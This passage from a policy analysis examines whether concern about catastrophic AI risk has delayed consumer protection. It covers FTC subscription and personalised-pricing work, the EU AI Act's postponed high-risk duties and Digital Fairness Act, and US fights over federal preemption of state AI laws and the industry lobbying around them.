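The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued. A federal appeals court struck down the rule on procedural grounds on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply with its main provisions. When a proposed rule would affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, the FTC must first publish a preliminary analysis of the rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. The FTC initially estimated that this rule would fall below the threshold. After an administrative law judge found otherwise, the agency published a final analysis but never produced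 the preliminary one. *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026), by Gibson Dunn, the law firm that argued the industry's case, explains that the court invalidated the entire rule on this ground.

The ruling restored a 1973 rule. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, the rule covers only "prenotification" plans, in which a seller announces a product and ships it unless the customer refuses, as book clubs used to do. It does not cover AI subscriptions that renew automatically.

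Few observers expected Ferguson to try again. He had told Congress in May 2025 that the agency protects consumers most "when we take bad actors to court and win judgments", rather than by spending years on a rule. Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026) quotes this testimony to explain its lawyers' surprise when the agency restarted the process in March 2026. The restart is tentative, since the agency included no draft text in its notice and asked whether a new rule is necessary (Regulatory Oversight, 2026).

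BCLP's *I'm Not Dead Yet* (2026) calls the notice the beginning of a "years-long process", because the FTC still has to consider the first round of comments, propose a text, take comments on that text and write a final version. In the meantime, local governments have begun to act. New York City announced its own cancellation rules in July 2026, according to Bode's *click to cancel*.

The warnings about catastrophic risk do not explain this delay well. Khan's FTC proposed the rule in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, and worked on it through the height of the extinction debate. The court's decision came about a year before the AI investigation began. The agency's mistake over the preliminary analysis has delayed subscribers' protection by years, and no evidence suggests that the agency made it because AI left it short of time.

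### Amazon Prime

The agency can still achieve a lot by bringing cases under ROSCA without the rule, as its largest one shows. In June 2023, three weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its delivery and entertainment subscription. It accused Amazon of designing its checkout pages so that people joined Prime without meaning to, and of making it hard to cancel. Amazon internally called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. According to the FTC, the process had four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

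On 17 September 2025, shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had violated ROSCA by taking customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled on 25 September, a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, an average of about $43 each. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

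The case began under a Democratic chair, continued through the Bletchley summit and the arguments over California's frontier-model bills, and ended under a Republican chair. Jones and Baumgartner's theory predicts this persistence for an agency that already has a suitable law. In April 2025 the FTC brought a similar case against Uber over its subscription service, alleging that some customers had to go through up to 23 screens to cancel.

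ROSCA requires sellers to offer a "simple" way to cancel but does not define "simple", so the FTC may have to argue about the number of clicks in every case. A rule could set the standard for all sellers in advance. The FTC can justify years of litigation against a company with Amazon's revenue, but usually not against the many small sellers whose cancellation pages are equally irritating.

### The study of personalised pricing

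The FTC has moved more slowly on personalised pricing. In July 2024 all five of its commissioners voted to demand information from companies that help retailers set prices, including Mastercard and Accenture. The agency can order a study like this without suspecting anyone of an offence.

FTC staff published interim findings in January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. They found that retailers could use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping baskets to set prices. The Record reported that the six companies examined so far worked with as many as 250 clients, from grocery stores to clothing chains, but that the findings did not make clear how extensively each company profiled consumers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study* notes that the staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law.

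The study found that 250 companies bought pricing services, some of which can personalise prices. It does not show how many companies used them that way or how much anyone overpaid, so the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) goes too far in writing that the study confirmed the practice was widespread. Several examples in the findings were hypothetical, including a new parent who sees higher-priced baby thermometers first.

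Ferguson, who was not yet chairman, objected to the early release. He wanted the staff to finish a "final, fact-based report" instead of rushing to meet a political deadline. The agency does not appear to have published one since he became chairman, although it told Congress at a hearing in April 2026 that staff were still working on the subject. Ferguson mentioned a possible policy statement on personalised pricing at the hearing, according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026). That month, the agency also began considering a rule on fees and price disclosure for online delivery and groceries.

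The policy statement appeared in draft on 19 August 2026, after the AI investigation had begun. In it, the FTC admits that Congress has not given it a general power to ban personalised pricing, and it relies instead on the law of deception. Durbin (2026), in *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*, quotes Ferguson's reasoning that people who see a listed price expect everyone else to see the same one. Where they reasonably expect that, a seller that personalises the price should clearly disclose that it does so, the basis for the personalisation, and the types of data it used.

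Unlike New York's label, this would tell shoppers what kinds of data a company had used. The draft's examples include a food-delivery company that charges more because its data suggest the customer cannot easily leave home, and a hotel that raises its rate for someone travelling to a funeral. Under this approach, a hotel that disclosed this practice would no longer be deceiving anyone, so the FTC would have to argue that the price was unfair, which is harder. Random price tests, like those Instacart described, would probably not count as personalised pricing.

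A policy statement also has less force than a rule. It explains how the agency reads the existing law, but the FTC must still prove its case against each company and generally could not fine a first offender. Business groups still want the statement withdrawn. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, says the agency lacks evidence of a widespread problem, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026). In *Trump FTC Disappoints with Khan-tinued Biz Reg*, Palomarez (2026) observes that the chairman now relies on the kind of hypothetical example he criticised in 2025. His point is fair, and a finished study might have answered it. Palomarez, who heads the United States Hispanic Business Council, also fears that small shops will stop offering discounts because they cannot afford a lawyer to write the disclosure.

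### Did the AI investigation reduce consumer work?

The FTC's resources began shrinking before the investigation. Congress gave it $430 million for the 2023 fiscal year and about $426 million for each of the next two. For 2026 the agency requested $383.6 million, about 10 per cent less than it received for 2025. It began the 2025 fiscal year with about 1,315 staff, and in May 2025 Ferguson told Congress that he planned to cut this number to about 1,100. These totals cover competition cases, such as challenges to mergers, as well as consumer protection.

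The planned cut is 215 people. Even a large team, with 20 people working full time on the AI investigation, would be less than a tenth of that number. The team's actual size is unknown, but it would have to be implausibly large to matter as much as the cuts. Each new assignment does strain a smaller agency more, however, because fewer colleagues can take over a reassigned lawyer's work.

The number of consumer cases the FTC has announced since summer 2026 is weak evidence of whether its AI investigation has displaced consumer work, because its cases take so long. It investigated Amazon for about two years before suing, and the case lasted two more. Most of the cases it announces in late 2026 will therefore result from decisions made before the AI investigation began. The first sign of displacement would be a fall in new consumer investigations, which the agency usually keeps confidential.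 The effect on lawsuits might not appear until 2027 or 2028.

The public record so far shows that the FTC's consumer work has continued. The pricing statement came out at least four weeks after the AI investigation began, and the same two commissioners approved it unanimously. In early September they gave the public more time to comment, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). Ferguson had been planning the statement since at least April, so its release shows that the AI investigation did not stop work already under way, but it doesn't show whether new projects are starting at the usual rate.

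The chairman's time may be the scarcest resource. Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force on AI that President Trump created in October 2026. The commission has five seats but has been working with two members. Trump dismissed both Democrats in March 2025, and a third commissioner left later that year. A rule on cancellation or a final statement on pricing needs much more of the two remaining commissioners' attention than a lawsuit that staff are already running. If the AI investigation does delay consumer protection, it is therefore most likely to delay unfinished rules and policies.

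Political direction has had a more visible effect, and it has not always favoured business. Ferguson came in promising to reverse Khan's "anti-business agenda". In December 2025 the agency cancelled its own order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews, and cited the administration's policy of removing burdens on AI development. It also withdrew a policy that required health apps to warn users when their medical data leaked, as Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* reports. But under Ferguson it also obtained $2.5 billion from Amazon, sued Uber and revived two of Khan's projects, on cancellation and pricing. Both concern the cost of living, which voters care about, and that probably explains their revival better than the AI debate does.

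### Is existing law enough?

Trump has said that the government can use existing laws against AI companies for any harm they cause. The FTC's record offers some support for this view. It opened the AI investigation without waiting for Congress, and in the Amazon case it used a 2010 law to win more money than most new AI laws allow in penalties. General laws also cover products that legislators had not imagined. A ban on misleading customers would still be current in three years, when a statute about chatbot subscriptions might be out of date.

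Consumer Reports agrees that these laws apply to AI but argues that they are not enough. Its 2026 paper is about financial services, where a model may decide who gets a loan and on what terms. Consumer Reports says traditional consumer protection assumes that harm comes from an identifiable product, that people can recognise and avoid the danger, and that the product stays much the same over time. AI systems can violate all of these assumptions. For example, American lenders must give reasons when they refuse a loan, but that requirement was not designed for models that weigh hundreds of variables, and the reasons may not tell the applicant what to do differently.

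The paper's survey also covered what would increase people's trust in a financial company's use of AI. Being able to opt out of AI-based decisions was chosen by 53 per cent, independent audits by 51 per cent, and a simple way to dispute a decision by 50 per cent. The FTC can sue a company that falsely promises any of these, and it can sometimes impose them in a settlement, but it has no general power to require them of companies that made no such promise.

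This argument is much stronger for hidden decisions than for subscriptions. A customer can see a $200 charge and notice that there is no cancel button, and the FTC can enforce a statute that carries fines for that problem. For subscriptions, the agency mostly lacks staff and a clear definition of "simple". A shopper who pays $2 more because of a phone's location may never find out, so nobody complains and no investigation starts. The FTC cannot ban that practice outright, and companies that disclose it may be able to continue.

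Existing law is weakest against catastrophic risk. The FTC can punish a developer that lies about its safeguards, but a developer that makes no promises is harder to act against until its model has injured someone. New legislation could require testing and incident reports before anyone is hurt, as New York and California do for frontier models. It could also let the FTC fine companies for a first deceptive practice. This single change would help against both false safety claims and misleading quotas.

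## The European Union's timetable for AI and consumer rules

The European Union (EU) AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires developers to test the most capable models before anyone is hurt. It also regulates AI that helps to decide matters such as whether a bank lends to someone. The duties for models began to apply in August 2025. The duties for decisions about individuals were due to follow a year later, but legislators postponed most of them days beforehand. Judging by the dates alone, the EU appears to favour protection against catastrophic risk.

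### Duties for models and duties for uses

The first set of duties falls on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. These developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in New York's and California's frontier-model laws. Developers of these models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Only these stricter duties have much to do with catastrophe, and they also cover large-scale harm to fundamental rights.

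The second set of rules applies according to what an AI system is used for, regardless of how capable it is. Annex III of the Act lists "high-risk" uses, including recruitment and border control. Annex I lists laws on products such as lifts and medical devices, in which AI may serve as a safety component. Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage their risks, check the training data for bias, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate enough.

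Annex III covers some commercial decisions about consumers. Its wording, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. It also includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. *Recital 58*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions the dangers of financial exclusion and discrimination. A lender cannot escape the duties by buying a system that also does other things. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines, one high-risk function within a system's intended purpose makes the whole system high-risk.

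The list leaves out car insurance, supermarket prices, usage quotas and subscriptions. The duties don't cap prices either, so a health insurer could meet all of them and still charge a customer more. The postponement therefore affects costly financial decisions and the discrimination that Buolamwini and others write about, but not most everyday commercial harms.

The consumer entries are also older than the 2023 extinction warnings. Credit scoring was in the Commission's first draft of April 2021, and national governments had added life and health insurance by the end of 2022. Both survived the 2023 negotiations, though the debate about frontier models put them at some risk because it could have defeated the whole Act. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, and the dispute took up much of the final weeks of bargaining.

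### The dates before and after the Digital Omnibus

Legislators changed the timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act to make it easier to carry out. The table compares the original dates, from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, with the new dates in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
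|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of these models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and insurance | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Council, which represents national governments, gave the AI Digital Omnibus Regulation its final approval on 29 June 2026. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the law did not defer the duties for general-purpose models.

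Under the original Act, the model duties began 12 months before the rules on credit scoring, and that gap has since grown to 28 months. The model duties were weaker in their first year than their early start suggests, because the Commission could not yet fine developers that ignored them. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

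The postponement may deprive consumers of more than 16 months of protection. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, unless it is intended for public authorities. If a company starts selling a credit-scoring system in November 2027, banks could keep using it unchanged for years without these safeguards. The original Act had the same exemption, but the new date gives companies 16 more months to qualify for it.

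Borrowers have some protection in the meantime. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that data-protection law restricts automated credit scores when lenders rely heavily on them. A new directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for an explanation of an automated assessment and for a person to review it. These rights help borrowers challenge a decision after it is made, whereas the AI Act should make suppliers look for bias before they sell the system.

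### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The official reasons for the delay are practical. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards that define requirements such as adequate accuracy, but those standards were late. Many of the national authorities that were to supervise the rules were late too. The legislators concluded in the Omnibus that keeping the August 2026 date could significantly increase costs. None of the law's 47 recitals, which explain the legislators' reasons, mentions catastrophic risk.

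The Commission had first proposed a more flexible delay. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties for Annex III would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. If it had confirmed this on 1 February 2027, the credit-scoring rules would have applied from that August. Legislators instead fixed the start date at 2 December 2027, which gave companies certainty but removed the chance of an earlier start for consumers.

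Industry had also pressed for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused. In September Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness had shaped the Commission's programme, called for a pause to the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood. In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

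This sequence fits poorly with the diversion claim. A developer using talk of catastrophe to escape present duties should welcome rules on frontier models, or at least prefer them to rules on present harms, but Mistral's chief executive asked for relief from both. Companies got a delay to the high-risk duties, which was easier to grant because those duties had not yet begun and affect banks, insurers, employers and manufacturers in every member state. The model duties were already in force when the Commission made its proposal, and they bind a small number of developers, who had a code of practice to follow.

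The official reason for the delay does not rule out crowding out, because officials seldom write into a law that other work held them up. It is more useful to look at which bodies were late. European standards bodies, whose committees consist largely of industry experts, were writing the standards, and national governments were setting up the authorities. Neither was responsible for the code of practice on general-purpose models, so work on the code is unlikely to have caused most of the delay. It may have slowed the Commission, which was overseeing the code while preparing guidelines on which uses count as high-risk, and which missed its February 2026 deadline for those guidelines. Some of its staff may well have been needed for both, but there is no public record of anyone moving from one to the other. Even if the Commission had finished the guidelines on time, the standards would still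 have been missing.

The Omnibus could create more competition of this kind. Under it, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, will also police many AI systems built on such a model when the same corporate group makes both. Its staff could then have to choose between testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities and investigating a complaint about a chatbot. In the recitals, legislators call on the Commission to give the office enough permanent, technically expert staff, but they leave the amount to the EU's budget process.

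The Omnibus was mainly meant to reduce the burden of regulation, but legislators also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and addresses harms that are already happening.

### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission abandoned another proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presumed that the company's fault led to what the system did. Someone who suspected that they had been refused a loan because of a faulty scoring system would otherwise have to prove this without seeing how the system worked.

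The Commission announced the withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement on the text. It completed the withdrawal that October. The announcement came on the last day of the Paris summit, where Vance attacked heavy regulation of AI. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, denied yielding to American pressure and said the aim was to make Europe more competitive.

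Concern about catastrophic risk is a poor explanation for the withdrawal, because it was losing favour with governments that week. Many people who worry about catastrophe also want developers to be liable for the damage their models do, so they lost a possible tool, as consumers did. However, a revised product liability directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not refused loans or excessive insurance premiums.

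### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The EU's main new proposal on everyday commercial harms is the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission presented on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling. The new act would be a regulation, so it would apply directly, without member states having to write it into their own law as they must with a directive. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call the act's name a misnomer because it would also govern selling offline.

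The most important change for subscriptions concerns free trials. Nordqvist's *EU proposal would require consent* (2026) explains that a company would have to remind customers before a trial ends and get their active acceptance before charging them. Someone who forgot about a trial of an AI assistant would lose access instead of paying. Other articles cover reminders before automatic renewals and ways to end a contract. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) adds that customers could insist on speaking to a human and would have clear rights when an AI agent buys something for them.

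The proposal would ban any online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It also lists ten designs that would always be illegal, such as fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways to refuse an offer. The Commission could add to the list without a new law, a power that would probably help an American regulator arguing over what counts as a "simple" cancellation.

The rule on personalised pricing is much narrower. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a seller could not use profiling to set a price in a way "reasonably likely to cause harm" if it knows with reasonable certainty that the buyer is a minor or vulnerable. The seller would not have to collect more data to find out. Vulnerability can include a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement, so a hotel that knowingly raised its rate for a grieving guest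 might break the rule. The rule would still allow a shop to charge an ordinary adult more because of their browsing history, which New York's unsigned One Fair Price Act would prohibit. However, the EU has required sellers to disclose automated personalised pricing since 2022, three years before New York did.

The Commission estimates that the measures would save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, including the value of their time. That is about €30 for each of the EU's 450 million consumers. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

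In early December 2026 the act was still a proposal, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on it. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, so if Parliament and the Council took 18 months to agree, it would start to protect consumers around the middle of 2029.

The Digital Fairness Act has progressed slowly for ordinary reasons. Tar's *EU Digital Fairness Act set for early 2026* (January 2025) reported that the Commission planned to spend a year gathering extensive evidence before making a proposal. The Commission later scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026 and kept to that schedule. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a think-tank report published during the preparation, advised the Commission to balance consumer protection against competitiveness and the single market.

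Concern for business also made the text weaker. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn addictive features, such as autoplay, off by default, but chose to require an off switch instead. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, notes that the impact assessment lists disruption to business models and to consumers' experience among the reasons. She works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group that wanted the stricter version, but she does not suggest that the AI safety debate influenced the choice.

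### Consumer law that already applies

Until the new act arrives, the 2005 directive covers AI products as it does any others. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, from the European consumer federation BEUC, describes the directive as a "safety net" that sets minimum requirements in every sector. Misleading claims about an AI subscription's quota have remained illegal while legislators postponed the high-risk duties.

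Italy's competition authority, which is also investigating Microsoft's Copilot price rise, used this law in June 2025 to open a case against the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. It alleged that DeepSeek had failed to warn users clearly that its chatbot can make things up. The authority closed the case around the start of 2026, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer and more prominent warnings. It imposed no fine and did not find that the company had broken the law. Still, in about six months it obtained the kind of warning that New York's legislators tried to require in a bill that Governor Hochul vetoed.

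The directive's general record is weaker. BEUC cites a study the Commission published in 2022 that found at least one manipulative design on 97 per cent of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. Domínguez de Olazábal says that existing law often prohibits such designs, but that regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* lists the Commission's explanations for weak protection, including insufficient enforcement, legal uncertainty and differences between national rules. The 2022 study came out before the extinction warnings of 2023, so those warnings cannot have caused the neglect it recorded.

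## The alliance against federal preemption and the case for pursuing both

One EU law can delay protection for consumers in every member state. American consumers depend less on a single legislature, because states pass most of the country's AI laws and New York can act while Congress does nothing. Federal preemption would make them more dependent on Congress. If Congress overrode state AI laws, it could remove the rules on frontier models and the rules on personalised pricing together, which gives supporters of each a reason to cooperate. Congress could also divide them by offering a federal law on catastrophic risk if they gave up the states' consumer laws. That bargain would be a clear case of crowding out, because consumers would lose existing protection in exchange for progress on catastrophic risk.

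### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) cites a Stanford count of 131 AI regulations that 43 states had enacted since 2016. In California alone, the ban threatened 20 laws and 30 proposals. The ban spared general laws that treat AI like any other product, so a state could still have sued over a misleading sales page. But New York's law requiring a label on algorithmic prices, which Governor Hochul signed that month, applies specifically to algorithms. The ban would probably have blocked enforcement of that law and of any state law on frontier models.

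The ban was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). A bill of this type can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but senators can challenge any part that has little to do with the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get around this by making the ban a condition for broadband grants.

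Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, counted 40 state attorneys general, 260 state legislators and more than 130 advocacy groups among the ban's opponents. They included the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reports that 17 Republican governors also opposed it. Groups that work on catastrophic risk, such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigned against the ban too. Child-safety campaigners wanted state rules for chatbots, consumer groups wanted state rules on scams and prices, and people worried about catastrophe hoped states would regulate frontier models because Congress had not.

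At the end of June the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, agreed a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. They cut the ban to five years and let states keep laws on child safety online, artists' voices and deceptive practices, provided these put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. There was no specific exception for laws on algorithmic pricing or frontier models, so the deal that came closest to passing would have given up both. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the amendment did "nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

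Blackburn withdrew a day later. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that she cited "problems with the language", while Cruz blamed outside interests and said the deal could otherwise have "passed easily". Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted with the majority once his deal collapsed. If Blackburn had not changed her mind, the alliance might well have lost.

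### The proposals that followed

Trump took up preemption again on 11 December 2025 with an executive order. According to AlgeriaTech's *Washington Draws a Line on State AI Regulation*, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. He also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump asked his staff to draft legislation for Congress. He exempted child-safety laws from that proposal but not consumer laws.

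By the time it published its proposals on 20 March 2026, the White House had decided to leave states their traditional powers over fraud and consumer protection as well as child safety, according to the newsletter article *The White House’s March 2026 AI Framework*. It still wanted Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop models.

Several drafts followed. The table shows what each would have given the supporters of frontier regulation and what states would have lost.

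| Proposal | Federal rules on frontier models | State laws overridden |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | None | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | None | Most AI-specific laws, for five years, with exceptions |
| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years |
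| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Much the same | Frontier-model laws |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Duty to prevent catastrophe, power to block models | State AI laws, extent unpublished |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Outside evaluators, court orders to block models | Frontier-model laws |
| Revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, December 2026 | Evaluations, power to block models | None that are stronger than the federal rules |

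By December, none of the three leading bills had passed, but their sponsors had all dropped the idea of overriding stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

### Was the trade on offer?

The Great American AI Act was the first detailed version of the bargain. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to back preemption. He persuaded Lori Trahan, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. The draft, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), offered the frontier rules in the table and $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced models.

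How much this would have harmed consumers depends on what counts as "specifically regulating" development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* reads the phrase narrowly. The draft exempted general laws and also rules on what happens after a company releases a model, so the firm expected laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to survive.

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies severe AI risks, is less confident. He expects courts to look at what a law does rather than what it is called. He cites a California ban on selling meat from pigs that the state considered inhumanely treated. The Supreme Court threw out the ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law already barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, the draft might override a state law that a chatbot company could obey only by retraining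 its model, even if the law never mentioned training.

Rules on most everyday commercial harms would probably survive that reasoning. A supermarket can obey a ban on personalised pricing by keeping customers' data out of its pricing program, and an AI company can advertise a weekly quota accurately without retraining anything. Rules on automated decisions were in more danger. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden parts of California's privacy regulations on such decisions, and the Colorado law that replaced that state's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. The Californian rules let people opt out of some automated decisions about matters such as loans. Consumer Reports' respondents most often said that being able to opt out would increase their trust.

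The June 2026 draft offered to trade some state consumer protections, though mostly not those on prices or subscriptions, for federal rules on frontier AI. The people with the most to gain from this trade rejected it. Bullock called the frontier rules the best anyone had proposed, but judged the draft harmful overall because it would override so much state law. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group focused on the dangers of advanced AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption. According to Roll Call, he argued that states had already done far more on "child safety and consumer protections" than the draft would.

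Bullock also describes a deal that could split the alliance. If Congress overrode only the states' frontier-model laws and replaced them with stronger federal ones, he expects an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community to support the bill or stay neutral. He thinks other opponents of preemption, including child-safety advocates, would probably do the same. Consumers would lose little directly under this deal, but consumer groups would lose some allies for the next fight over preemption, since people worried about catastrophe would have fewer state laws left to defend.

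The September talks in the Senate came closer to the feared bargain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays Reuters' account of a draft that would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. The negotiators published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the overridden laws would include those on pricing.

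Twenty organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September to reject such an exchange. They asked Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the children's group Common Sense Media, alongside the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisations behind the two famous warnings of 2023. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month, but this doesn't show that the letter was the cause.

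Consumer organisations gave more than they got in this letter. They signed a statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and asked for binding frontier standards and independent audits. The letter contains no request about prices, quotas or subscriptions, and it mentions further rules on children's chatbots only as another matter that deserves Congress's attention. Consumer groups gained support for keeping state laws, which is valuable mainly where a state has good ones.

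### What the companies lobbied for

The AI industry's largest political fund opposed politicians who repeat warnings of catastrophe. If the diversion claim were right, AI companies should welcome those politicians, or at least leave them alone.

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of an investment firm, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also one of its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The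 AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress. Stan (2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The race accounted for nearly 30 per cent of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on 68 seats.

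Leading the Future spent more on attacking the author of a law about catastrophic risk than on any other attack. Andreessen has long dismissed fears that AI will kill everyone, and Microsoft and Meta tried to block state laws on every kind of AI harm. Most of the effort against regulation has come from people who, like Clegg in 2023, play down catastrophe or say little about it.

OpenAI and xAI are harder to classify. Sam Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement, but OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 the next year, and its president now helps to fund Leading the Future. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 and often warns about superintelligence, but his company xAI meets its duties under California's current frontier law with what Bullock calls a "barebones" safety plan. This contrast between warnings and conduct is evidence of insincerity or inconsistency, but it does not show that the warnings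 earned the companies leniency over harms to ordinary consumers.

Anthropic has mostly backed rules on frontier models. It said in 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53 a year later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium and gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company also gave millions to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that the money not be used for elections.

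In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department would need a court's approval to block a dangerous model, and neither state legislatures nor state courts could suspend one because of catastrophic risk. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

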